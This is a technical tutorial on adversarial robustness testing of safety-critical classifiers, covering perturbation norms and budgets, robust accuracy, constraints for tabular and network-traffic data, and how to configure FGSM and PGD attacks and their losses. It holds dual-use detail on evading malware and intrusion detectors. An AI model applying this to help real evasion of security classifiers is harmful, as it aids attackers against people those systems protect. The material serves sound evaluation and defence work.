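# Testing safety-critical classifiers against adversarial perturbations of increasing size

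## Background: classifiers, label flips and perturbation budgets

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a photograph of a road sign by type, a scan of a tumour as "benign" or "malignant", or an email attachment as "harmless" or "malware". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of inputs in a held-out test set that it labels correctly. An adversarial robustness test measures how many of those inputs it still labels correctly after someone makes whatever small changes cause the most errors. Testers repeat the measurement with larger and larger permitted changes, because a classifier that stays accurate under tiny changes may become much less accurate under slightly larger ones.

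### Scores, labels and margins

A neural network classifier takes its input as a list of numbers, x (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in each colour), and computes one score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score, which *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) writes as the argmax of the score vector. With only two classes, a single score is enough. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) studies malware detectors that label a file legitimate if its score is below zero and malicious otherwise.

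The *margin* of an input is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. If a stop sign gets 4.1 for "stop", 3.8 for "yield" and 0.2 for every other class, the margin is 0.3 and the label is right. A negative margin means the label is wrong. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie, so the label changes when a perturbation moves an input across the boundary.

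How hard an input is to attack depends on how far it has to move before the margin reaches zero. A large margin does not show that this distance is large, because the margin is measured in units of score and the distance in units of input. For example, multiplying every score by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any label or making any input harder to attack.

### Adversarial examples

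An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. The change is usually small enough that the correct answer stays the same. Two groups reported such inputs for modern classifiers in 2013. Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient of the classifier's score (the direction in which the score changes fastest) to get malicious PDF files past neural networks and support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade the linear detector they attacked. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues similarly fooled deep image networks with changes that the eye can hardly see, and introduced the term "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow,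 Shlens and Szegedy, 2014; presented in 2015) gave a simple explanation for them and a fast, one-step attack.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace adversarial machine learning back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Position* (2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem but describes progress even on that as slow.

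### Norms and the perturbation budget

The altered input is x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the *perturbation*, a list of changes with one entry for each input value. A norm measures the size of this perturbation as a single number, so that a "slight" change can be defined precisely. Most papers use one of two norms.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any one value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. A limit on this norm lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by no more than the limit. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²). A limit on this norm lets the attacker make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them.

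The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the tester allows the attack to make, in a stated norm and unit. Image researchers usually rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often give ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of 255. For example, ε = 8/255 allows the attack to shift each value by up to eight levels.

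A perturbation budget means very little unless its norm is stated. In ℓ∞, a budget of ε = 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle. The same number is a much smaller budget in ℓ2. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times a budget of 0.5.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption behind the limit, which is that a change this small does not alter the true class, so the label should not change either. If the budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a real 7, labelling the result a 7 is not an error.

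### Flips, minimum perturbations and robust accuracy

A *label flip* occurs when an attack makes the classifier mislabel an input that it labels correctly in its original form. An input's *minimum perturbation* is the size of the smallest change that flips its label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define it for a two-class score f as the smallest ‖r‖₂ for which f(x)·f(x + r) ≤ 0. The inequality holds exactly when the score reaches zero or changes sign, so the minimum perturbation is the distance from x to the decision boundary.

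The size of the smallest perturbation that flips an image's label usually can't be calculated exactly for a large network. If an attack flips the label with a change of size 0.04, the minimum is at most 0.04, but a change of size 0.01 might also have been enough.

*Robust accuracy* at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may flip inputs that the first one missed. *Certified accuracy* gives a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs for which there is a mathematical proof that the classifier's label stays correct under every perturbation within the budget.

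Many papers report the *attack success rate* instead of accuracy under attack, and the two are easy to confuse. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide the number of flips by the number of inputs the classifier originally got right, whereas accuracy under attack is a share of the whole test set. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack flips 540 of those. The attack success rate is 60%. Accuracy under attack is 36%, not 40%, because the 100 images that were wrong from the start still count as wrong. Carlini and colleagues also warn that papers differ over whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input, so it is worth checking each paper's definition before comparing figures.

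### What the attacker wants and knows

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. An input therefore has a separate minimum perturbation for each target class, and the untargeted minimum is the smallest of them. The distinction disappears with two classes, but it matters with dozens of road signs, because turning "stop" into "speed limit 80" has different consequences from turning "speed limit 70" into "speed limit 80". Biggio and Roli call untargeted and targeted attacks error-generic and error-specific, and reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.

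The other distinction concerns knowledge. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its trained parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker cannot look inside. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks on deployed classifiers along the same line. Dong and colleagues split the black-box case further, by what the attacker has to work with:

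- a substitute model, on which the attacker builds adversarial examples in the hope that they carry over to the real one;
- the scores that the real model returns to queries;
- only the labels that it returns.

A tester should normally assume a white-box attacker, even if nobody outside the company will ever see the system's parameters. Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not the reverse. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. Biggio and Roli point out that even a supposedly ignorant attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and so has a fair idea of the data behind it.

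### Why tiny directed changes work: the linear classifier

A change too small to notice can flip a label that much heavier noise leaves unchanged. A short calculation for the simplest possible classifier shows how this happens.

Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b: multiply each input value by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. If no entry of δ exceeds ε in size, no term can exceed ε|wᵢ|, so the score moves by at most

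ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The attacker reaches this limit by moving every value by the full ε, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. This assumes that every pixel can change by that much in the required direction, whereas one that is already black cannot get darker. The label flips once the limit reaches the original score, so the minimum perturbation in ℓ∞ is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

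Suppose a linear classifier takes the 3,072 values of a small colour image, every weight has a size of 0.01, and the score starts at 1.0. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, and 1.0 / 30.72 is about 0.033, or 8.3/255. Shifting each value by about eight brightness levels out of 255, in the direction that lowers the score, therefore flips the label.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. Each value moves by 0.033, up or down with equal probability, so roughly half the terms raise the score, half lower it, and they mostly cancel. The total change has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε√(Σ wᵢ²), or about 0.018, so the score typically stays between 0.98 and 1.02. A flip would require a change of 55 standard deviations, which will not happen.

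The two perturbations have the same size in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and differ only in direction. The directed one has a larger effect than the random one by a factor of √3072, about 55. This factor grows with the number of inputs, n. If the weights keep their size, the directed effect grows in proportion to n and the random effect only in proportion to √n. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on this effect, arguing that many imperceptible changes can add up to one large change in the output. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, in ℓ2, a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its robustness to directed changes by a factor of order √n.

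Real data support this. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. A directed change of average length 0.08 switched the label. Random noise had to reach an average length of 0.97 before one draw in a hundred switched it. The classifier therefore withstood random changes longer than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit, which was 0.72. In a similar experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a linear model's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the digits after the change.

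Neural networks also tolerate random noise better than changes directed at causing errors. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The images became hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Directed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Linearity may not explain why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from images to their adversarial versions and found that it crosses many linear pieces of the network, whereas Goodfellow's argument assumes a single one. The example above is therefore exact for linear models but only a guide for deep ones. The direction of a perturbation matters in both, so adding random noise to a test set can't replace testing with an attack.

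### What makes a classifier safety-critical

For these tests, a classifier is safety-critical if some of its errors cause severe harm and others cause less. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard medical example, in which calling a malignant tumour benign harms the patient far more than the reverse. Zhang and Evans make the same point about malware that passes as a harmless program. Both papers use a cost matrix with a row for each true class, a column for each wrong label, and a zero wherever a flip does no meaningful harm.

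An average over the whole test set ignores the unequal costs of different flips. With ten equally common classes, a classifier can have a robust accuracy of 90% even if an attack flips every input of one class, and that class may be the safety-critical one. It is therefore useful to measure *worst-class robust accuracy*, the lowest robust accuracy of any class. Unequal costs also make the task somewhat easier. Zhang and Evans argue that preventing every flip between every pair of classes nearly amounts to requiring a perfect classifier, while preventing only the few harmful flips is a more reasonable goal.

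### Why test the worst case

One reason is that somebody may attack the system. People who write malware and spam already attack classifiers, and they gain from every flip in their favour. *Auto-ART* (2026) points out that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names adversarial examples in its requirements for high-risk systems but does not specify how to test for them.

An attacker is not always plausible. Carlini and colleagues concede that real adversaries may have little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs, and it is hard to see who would tamper with the pixels of a routine scan. Their other argument for adversarial testing applies even without an attacker. The world disturbs inputs in ways that nobody can list in advance, and random testing is very bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1%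 chance of finding a failure, so the tester will almost certainly be unable to distinguish it from a system that never fails. A car fleet that classifies billions of images will probably encounter some of those failures.

A worst-case test doesn't require engineers to predict every cause of a disturbance, because the budget limits only the disturbance's size. If no perturbation within ε flips an input, no sensor noise, compression artefact or speck of dust that changes the input by less than ε can flip it, including kinds that no engineer thought of. The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than the budget, and tilting a camera by a few degrees can change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

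An input that flips under attack may never flip in ordinary use. In the linear example, random noise would never produce the pattern that flipped the label. A robust accuracy of 40% therefore does not mean that 60% of labels will be wrong on the road. If an attacker is likely, the tester can treat each flip as something the attacker could cause. Otherwise, a flip means that the bound has failed for that input, and the tester needs other evidence of how often such disturbances occur.

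## Choosing the perturbation measure and the range of budgets

Before running any attack, a tester has to decide what the attacker may change, how to measure the change, which budgets to try and which budget to use for the pass-or-fail decision. A bad choice can make a fragile classifier look robust even if the attack works perfectly. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a *threat model*, which they define as the stated assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities.

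### What the attacker can change

Testers usually assume that an attacker can set every pixel of an image directly, but this assumption often doesn't fit other data. A network intrusion detector, for example, classifies *flows*, which are numerical summaries of the packets that two computers exchange. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested detectors that use 82 features per flow and let the attack change only 42 of them. Attackers decide what their own machine sends and when, so the attack could alter packet sizes and timing, but not the victim's replies or the protocol fields.

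If a system takes several inputs, the result depends on how many of them the attacker can alter. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, trained classifiers to predict whether the price of gold would rise or fall the next day. The inputs were two images of the same market data, a price chart and a grid of technical indicators. Ma scored the classifiers by Matthews correlation, which is 1 if every prediction is right, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every prediction is wrong. One classifier scored 0.121 on unmodified images. With a budget of 1/255, an attack on the indicator image alone reduced the score to 0.084, and an attack on both images reduced it to −0.072.

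The tester can also leave out errors that do little harm. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked only inputs from each dataset's critical class, such as phishing addresses, malware or botnet traffic.

### Choosing a norm

ℓ∞ and ℓ2 suit images and other data with continuous values. If the features are binary, such as whether a program calls a certain function, a small change to one of them makes no sense. Carlini and colleagues suggest the ℓ0 norm for such data, which counts how many values change.

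Budgets in different norms are not comparable. For an input with n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a 32×32 colour image allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, as calculated earlier. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is much stricter for changes spread evenly, allowing only about 2.3/255 per value. But it also lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. Each budget therefore permits some changes that the other forbids. The conversion also depends on image size. At 224×224 pixels, the same 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 12.2. A tester who cares about both kinds of change needs a separate set of budgets for each norm.

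Two attacks with the same norm and the same ε may use very different amounts of the budget. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked small networks that classify handwritten digits. One attack changed every pixel by the full ε. Another, under the same ℓ∞ limit, scaled the gradient so that only its largest entry reached ε and the other pixels changed less. An undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy to the first attack and 5.5 to the second.

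### Converting the budget into the model's units

Many image classifiers do not work on raw pixel values. Their code first *standardises* each value by subtracting the mean μ of its colour channel and dividing by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

A change of δ in x becomes a change of δ/σ in z, so the budget needs the same division. With ε = 8/255 and σ = 0.229, a common setting for the red channel of photographs, the budget in standardised units is

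0.0314 / 0.229 ≈ 0.137.

If the tester forgets to rescale the budget and applies 8/255 directly to the standardised values, the raw pixels move by only 0.0314 × 0.229 ≈ 0.0072, or about 1.8/255. The test then uses less than a quarter of the intended budget, and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

Ma converts the budget, the attack's step size and the range of valid values to standardised units. Raw pixels lie between 0 and 1, so standardised pixels lie between (0 − μ)/σ and (1 − μ)/σ, or −2.12 and 2.25 when μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229. An attack that wrongly clips standardised values to between 0 and 1 makes the classifier look worse than it is, because it turns every black pixel into an average grey, a change of about 124 brightness levels.

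To catch both mistakes, the tester can convert a few attacked images back to raw pixels and measure the largest change. If the stated budget is eight levels and no pixel moves by more than two, something is wrong. The same check exposes attacks that cannot reach their stated budget. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained income classifiers on attacked data with a nominal ε of 0.3. They point out that their training attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the original input, so it could not move any feature by more than 0.10. Their evaluation attack took larger steps.

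In tabular data (named features in rows, as in a spreadsheet), one standardised unit means a different amount for each feature, so it helps to convert the budget back to the features' original units. Zaro took logarithms of the features before standardising them. A change of ε then multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale. The median factor over the 42 features was 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. For a feature with the median factor, a count of 99 packets could rise to 189 at the smaller budget and 499 at the larger. A security engineer can judge whether an attacker could cause such an increase much more easily than they can judge a budget of "ε = 0.2".

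### The range and the grid

The sweep starts at a budget of zero, which gives the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The tester also needs to find the largest budget at which people would still give the true label, since a changed prediction beyond that point may not be an error.

The upper limit on the budget depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read handwritten digits with ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, unrecognisable. For a medical classifier, the tester could show radiologists attacked scans at increasing budgets and stop where their answers start to change. Tabular data has no such established limit. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reports that nobody had checked the proposed measures of a "noticeable" change to tabular data against human judgement, so it uses ℓ2 instead.

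The sweep should still continue past the human limit, to budgets at which every label should flip. Flips at these budgets show whether the attack works and don't count against the classifier. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy on a ten-class problem is still 60% at that budget, the attack is broken, and the accuracies measured at smaller budgets are probably too high as well. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every input.

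The grid of budgets should be densest where accuracy falls fastest, because the test does not measure accuracy between neighbouring budgets. Zaro used budgets of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Against an attack that repeatedly queries the detector's score, a small convolutional network detected 99.3% of malicious flows at 0.1, 90.9% at 0.2 and 18.7% at 0.5. Most of the drop occurred between 0.2 and 0.5, so the results do not show whether the detector fails at 0.25 or at 0.45.

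The steep part can also lie very close to zero. One of Ma's networks dropped from a Matthews correlation of 0.082, barely better than guessing, to −0.999 at a budget of 0.25/255. A grid that started at 1/255 would have missed the whole decline. (An ordinary image file can't store a quarter of a brightness level, so an attacker could not deliver this particular change in such a file. It still shows that the decision boundary is extremely close.)

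Testers don't know in advance where accuracy will fall most steeply, so it makes sense to start with a coarse grid in which each budget is double the previous one. They can then add budgets between any two neighbours where accuracy drops sharply, as long as the test set is large enough to distinguish the accuracies at these more closely spaced budgets.

### Fixing the verdict budget in advance

Testers can add budgets after seeing the first results without harming the curve, but before running any attack they should choose the budget that decides whether the classifier passes. In Zaro's results, the convolutional network scored 90.9% at a budget of 0.2 and 18.7% at 0.5, so a tester who chose between these budgets afterwards could make the network pass or fail.

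This number should not exceed the human limit, and it should be based on what an attacker or the environment could plausibly do. Zaro based the robustness score on budgets up to 0.2, reasoning that attackers who control their own traffic can roughly double a typical feature, and kept 0.5 as a stress test outside the score. The tester has to justify the choice for the system being tested. For example, researchers often use 8/255 for photographs, but that doesn't justify using it for a tumour scan.

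### Tables, network traffic and malware

The set of all inputs within the budget is often called a *ball* around the original. For images, nearly every point in the ball is a possible picture once the values are rounded and clipped to the valid range. For tabular data, the ball also contains inputs that cannot exist. It may include a network flow whose average packet is longer than its longest packet, or a web address shorter than the hostname inside it. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that an attack designed for images, when run on tabular data, produced values as high as 247,739 in a feature that should contain only category codes.

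To keep the attack among possible inputs, the tester adds constraints:

- **Fixed features** keep their original values. Rivas and Frank let the attack change six of 102 input values, because the other 96 encode categories.
- **Integer features** go back to whole numbers after each change, and the attack clips every feature to a plausible range.
- **Dependent features** follow from the others. If the attack changes a flow's duration, the code recomputes bytes per second from the new duration.

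*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, sorts constraints in a similar way and found 13 studies that addressed all three types. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation* found that the constraints added little to the running time, so speed is not a strong reason to leave them out.

Ignoring the constraints can bias the result in either direction. If the tester counts impossible inputs as flips, the classifier looks weaker than it is. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises Pierazzi and colleagues' explanation that changing a real object to shift one feature also shifts others, so attacks that change feature values directly succeed more often than real attacks could. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) therefore treat their unconstrained results as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as evidence that an attacker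 could generate the traffic.

The opposite bias appears when the tester discards impossible inputs but runs an attack that is not designed to avoid them. Most of its attempts then fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. Simonetto and colleagues count every invalid input as a failed attack, but they use an attack that searches for valid ones. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it reduced one phishing detector's accuracy from 93.6% to 8.9% and another's from 93.3% to 58.0%. For classifiers without adversarial training, they found no relationship between robustness to unconstrained and constrained attacks, so a tester who used the unconstrained attack to choose between such models could easily pick the wrong one.

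Constrained attacks can also be too weak. According to *CaFA* (2025), earlier attacks that respected the constraints rarely succeeded, and their designers concluded that the constraints themselves make classifiers more robust. *CaFA*'s own attack, which also tries to minimise the attacker's effort, succeeded more often and with less effort than the leading alternatives, so at least some of that apparent robustness came from poor searching. The malware detectors in *TabularBench* kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under attack without any special training, but the data has 24,222 features, and most of them take part in every constraint, so the result could mean either that the detectors are robust or that the search is too hard for the attack.

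Constraining the perturbations does not always change the test result. Zaro found that between 74% and 93% of altered flows broke an arithmetic relation between features, and repeated the attacks with every relation recomputed after each step. At ε = 0.5, the convolutional network's detection rate was 18.7% without recomputation and 20.7% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The repaired flows satisfy the relations, but Zaro cautions that some may still not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

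### Random noise at the same budgets

At every budget, the tester should also measure accuracy under random noise of the same size, measured in the same norm. This control separates the effect of the perturbation's direction from the effect of its size.

*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for two small detectors built from simulated quantum circuits, with ordinary accuracies of 86.8% and 92.2%. The table gives the share of initially detected attack samples that each method flipped.

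| Budget | 86.8% detector, gradient attack | 86.8% detector, random noise | 92.2% detector, gradient attack | 92.2% detector, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48.9% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 53.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 60.0% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 91.1% | 26.7% | 71.7% | 3.5% |

At a budget of 0.05 (1.6% of the feature range), the gradient attack flipped 24 times as many labels as noise on the weaker detector. At 0.50 the ratio fell to about three, because large enough noise pushes samples across the decision boundary by chance. These results come from only 45 and 60 samples. The attack altered four mathematical combinations of the original 78 features, so the budgets don't correspond to any particular change in traffic.

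The comparison between random noise and an attack also depends on how the noise is drawn. Ajmal and colleagues drew each change uniformly between −ε and ε. The typical ℓ2 size of this noise is about 58% of what an attack reaches by moving every value by the full ε, so part of the gap in the table comes from the noise being smaller. Zaro avoided this by moving every feature by the full ε, up or down at random. At ε = 0.5, the convolutional network still detected 96.7% of malicious flows under this noise, compared with 22.0% under a gradient attack with full access to the model.

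Testing one random perturbation per input estimates how often undirected noise causes errors. Trying many per input and keeping the worst is a crude attack, for which Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 draws. If this attack finds label changes that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs repair.

### The dispute over ℓp threat models

ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 belong to a family called ℓp norms. Critics object that real attackers have no reason to stay inside a small ℓp ball. Someone who writes malware needs the file to keep working, and it doesn't matter how different it looks. *PLAA* (2026) makes the same point about malicious network traffic, which has to obey the protocol's rules but need not resemble the original. Carlini and colleagues accept much of this, and call the ℓp threat model "highly limited".

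They reply that failure inside the ℓp ball is still informative. Robustness to small ℓp changes does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but a classifier that fails against small changes will "almost certainly" fail against attackers who can do more. A precise limit also lets others check the claim.

The reply works if the real attacker can make the changes that the ball allows. Someone who uploads an image file can set its pixels freely, so they could cause a flip found at 2/255. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't shift every pixel in the camera's image by a chosen amount, and nobody can send a network flow whose features are arithmetically inconsistent. In these last two cases, failure shows that the decision boundary is close to the input, but the tester needs separate evidence that any real change would push the input across it. Constraints on the perturbation are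 therefore especially important for tabular data and network traffic.

A classifier that withstands small perturbations may still miss unfamiliar kinds of attack. Zaro retrained each detector with one family of attacks left out, then measured how much of that family it caught. A transformer-based detector that kept at least 94.6% detection at budgets up to 0.2 caught on average only 22.8% of the unfamiliar attacks. Two tree-based detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, tied at 99.7% under perturbation but caught 76.2% and 40.2% of the unfamiliar attacks, respectively. These results don't contradict the robustness scores, because a new family of attacks is not a small change to an old one, but they do show that high scores don't establish general security. For image classifiers claimed to be generally robust, Carlini and colleagues recommend adding rotations, shifts and common kinds of image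 corruption to the test.

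## Running gradient-based attacks at every budget

For each budget on the list, the tester searches the ball around each input for a point that the classifier labels wrongly. An image has too many neighbours to try them all, so most attacks follow the gradient. A white-box tester can compute the gradient with one forward pass, which gives the scores, and one backward pass.

These attacks fall into two families. A *fixed-budget* attack searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that makes the classifier as wrong as possible. A *minimum-norm* attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If the tester configures either kind badly, the classifier looks more robust than it is.

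### One step: FGSM

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) is a one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It uses a *loss*, L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an input x with true label y.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L(x, y). Its signs show whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss.
2. Move every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).
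3. Clip the result to the valid range, usually 0 to 1, so that it is still an image.

On a linear classifier, FGSM is the best possible ℓ∞ attack because the gradient is the same everywhere. On a deep network, the gradient at x is only reliable close to x and may be wrong once every pixel has moved by ε. FGSM also tests only one point per budget, so it can flip a label at 2/255 and fail to flip it at 8/255.

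FGSM takes little compute, so it is useful as a first check. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses it to get quick upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary. However, FGSM is too weak an attack to support a claim that a classifier is robust.

### Many steps: PGD

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Madry and colleagues published its standard form in 2018. In ℓ∞ it works like this:

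1. Start at a random point in the ball, x₀ = x + u, where each entry of u is a random number between −ε and ε. The gradient at the original input may be unhelpful, and a different start can lead to a different flip.
2. Take a signed step of size α: x̃ = xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)).
3. Project x̃ back into the ball. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, put it back at exactly ε. Then clip to between 0 and 1. The result is xₖ₊₁.
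4. Repeat for N steps, checking the label after each one.

For ℓ2, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. If the perturbation δ becomes longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

The check in step 4 is easy to leave out, and many implementations return only the last point they reached, even though a later step can undo a flip. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack software, therefore records the best perturbation from the whole run.

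Random starts do not suit the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, because they change nearly every pixel and use up the budget immediately. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) found that the least effective ℓ0 attacks on handwritten digits were those that used random starts.

### Scaling the steps with the budget

Besides ε, PGD has a step size α and a number of steps N. A pixel can move by at most α × N from its starting value. If α × N is too small, the attack cannot reach much of the ε-ball.

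With a step size of 0.01 and 20 steps, an attack can move each pixel by at most 0.20, so a run at ε = 0.30 is underpowered. If the attack starts from the original input, that run is identical to one at ε = 0.20. The measured accuracy then stays flat from ε = 0.20 onwards, which looks like robustness but is caused by the attack settings.

A random start only partly helps. At ε = 0.30, a pixel that needs to end up at +0.30 can get there only if it starts at +0.10 or above, and only a third of random starts do. To reach any point from any start, the attack has to be able to cross the whole ball:

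α × N ≥ 2ε.

The simplest way to satisfy this at every budget is to make the step a fixed fraction of ε. The table compares a constant step with a step of ε/4.

| Budget ε | Distance across the ball (2ε) | Reach of 20 steps of 0.01 | Reach of 20 steps of ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.50 |

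A fixed step size is also a problem at the smallest budgets. At ε = 1/255, or about 0.004, a step of 0.01 is longer than the ball is wide. Each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its allowed range, so the attack can test only the corners of the ball.

The step size times the number of steps should comfortably exceed 2ε, because the gradient changes direction along the way and some steps cancel others. An attack that can travel far enough may still be weak. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε over 100 iterations. A step size of ε/4 with momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next, most often gave the lowest accuracy, but the best setting varied from model to model.

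### Why cross-entropy can stall

The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, which developers also use to train most classifiers. It turns the scores z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and equals −log p_y, where y is the true class. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i.

When the classifier is confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient nearly vanishes. A tiny gradient would not be a problem by itself, because the signed step ignores its size, but the computer may round it to exactly 0.

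With two classes and a margin of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and p_y rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The first term becomes zero, and the attack stops pushing the true class's score down. At a margin of 110, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so the attack changes no pixels and the classifier appears robust. In 16-bit arithmetic, the whole gradient becomes zero at a margin of about 18.

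Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% accuracy on unperturbed images. At ε = 0.031, an attack with cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.7%, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. The scale of the network's scores caused a form of gradient masking. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective, even though it changes no label.

Margin-based losses avoid the problem by using the scores directly. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the margin with its sign reversed:

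max zᵢ − z_y, with the maximum over the wrong classes.

Its gradient contains no probabilities, so it doesn't fade as the classifier becomes confident. The loss still depends on the scale of the scores, though, and an extreme scale could in principle cause rounding trouble again. Croce and Hein's *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) removes the scale by dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

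DLR = (max zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

For the stop sign with scores of 4.1, 3.8 and 0.2, the formula gives −0.3/3.9, or about −0.077, and multiplying every score by ten leaves the result unchanged. The formula needs a third score, so for a two-class malware detector the tester can use the plain margin instead.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both margin losses for ignoring the scores of most other classes. It keeps cross-entropy but first rescales the scores at each step, so that the gap between the top two is a size at which rounding errors have little effect. The paper reports stronger attacks with this method than with the other losses on three image datasets.

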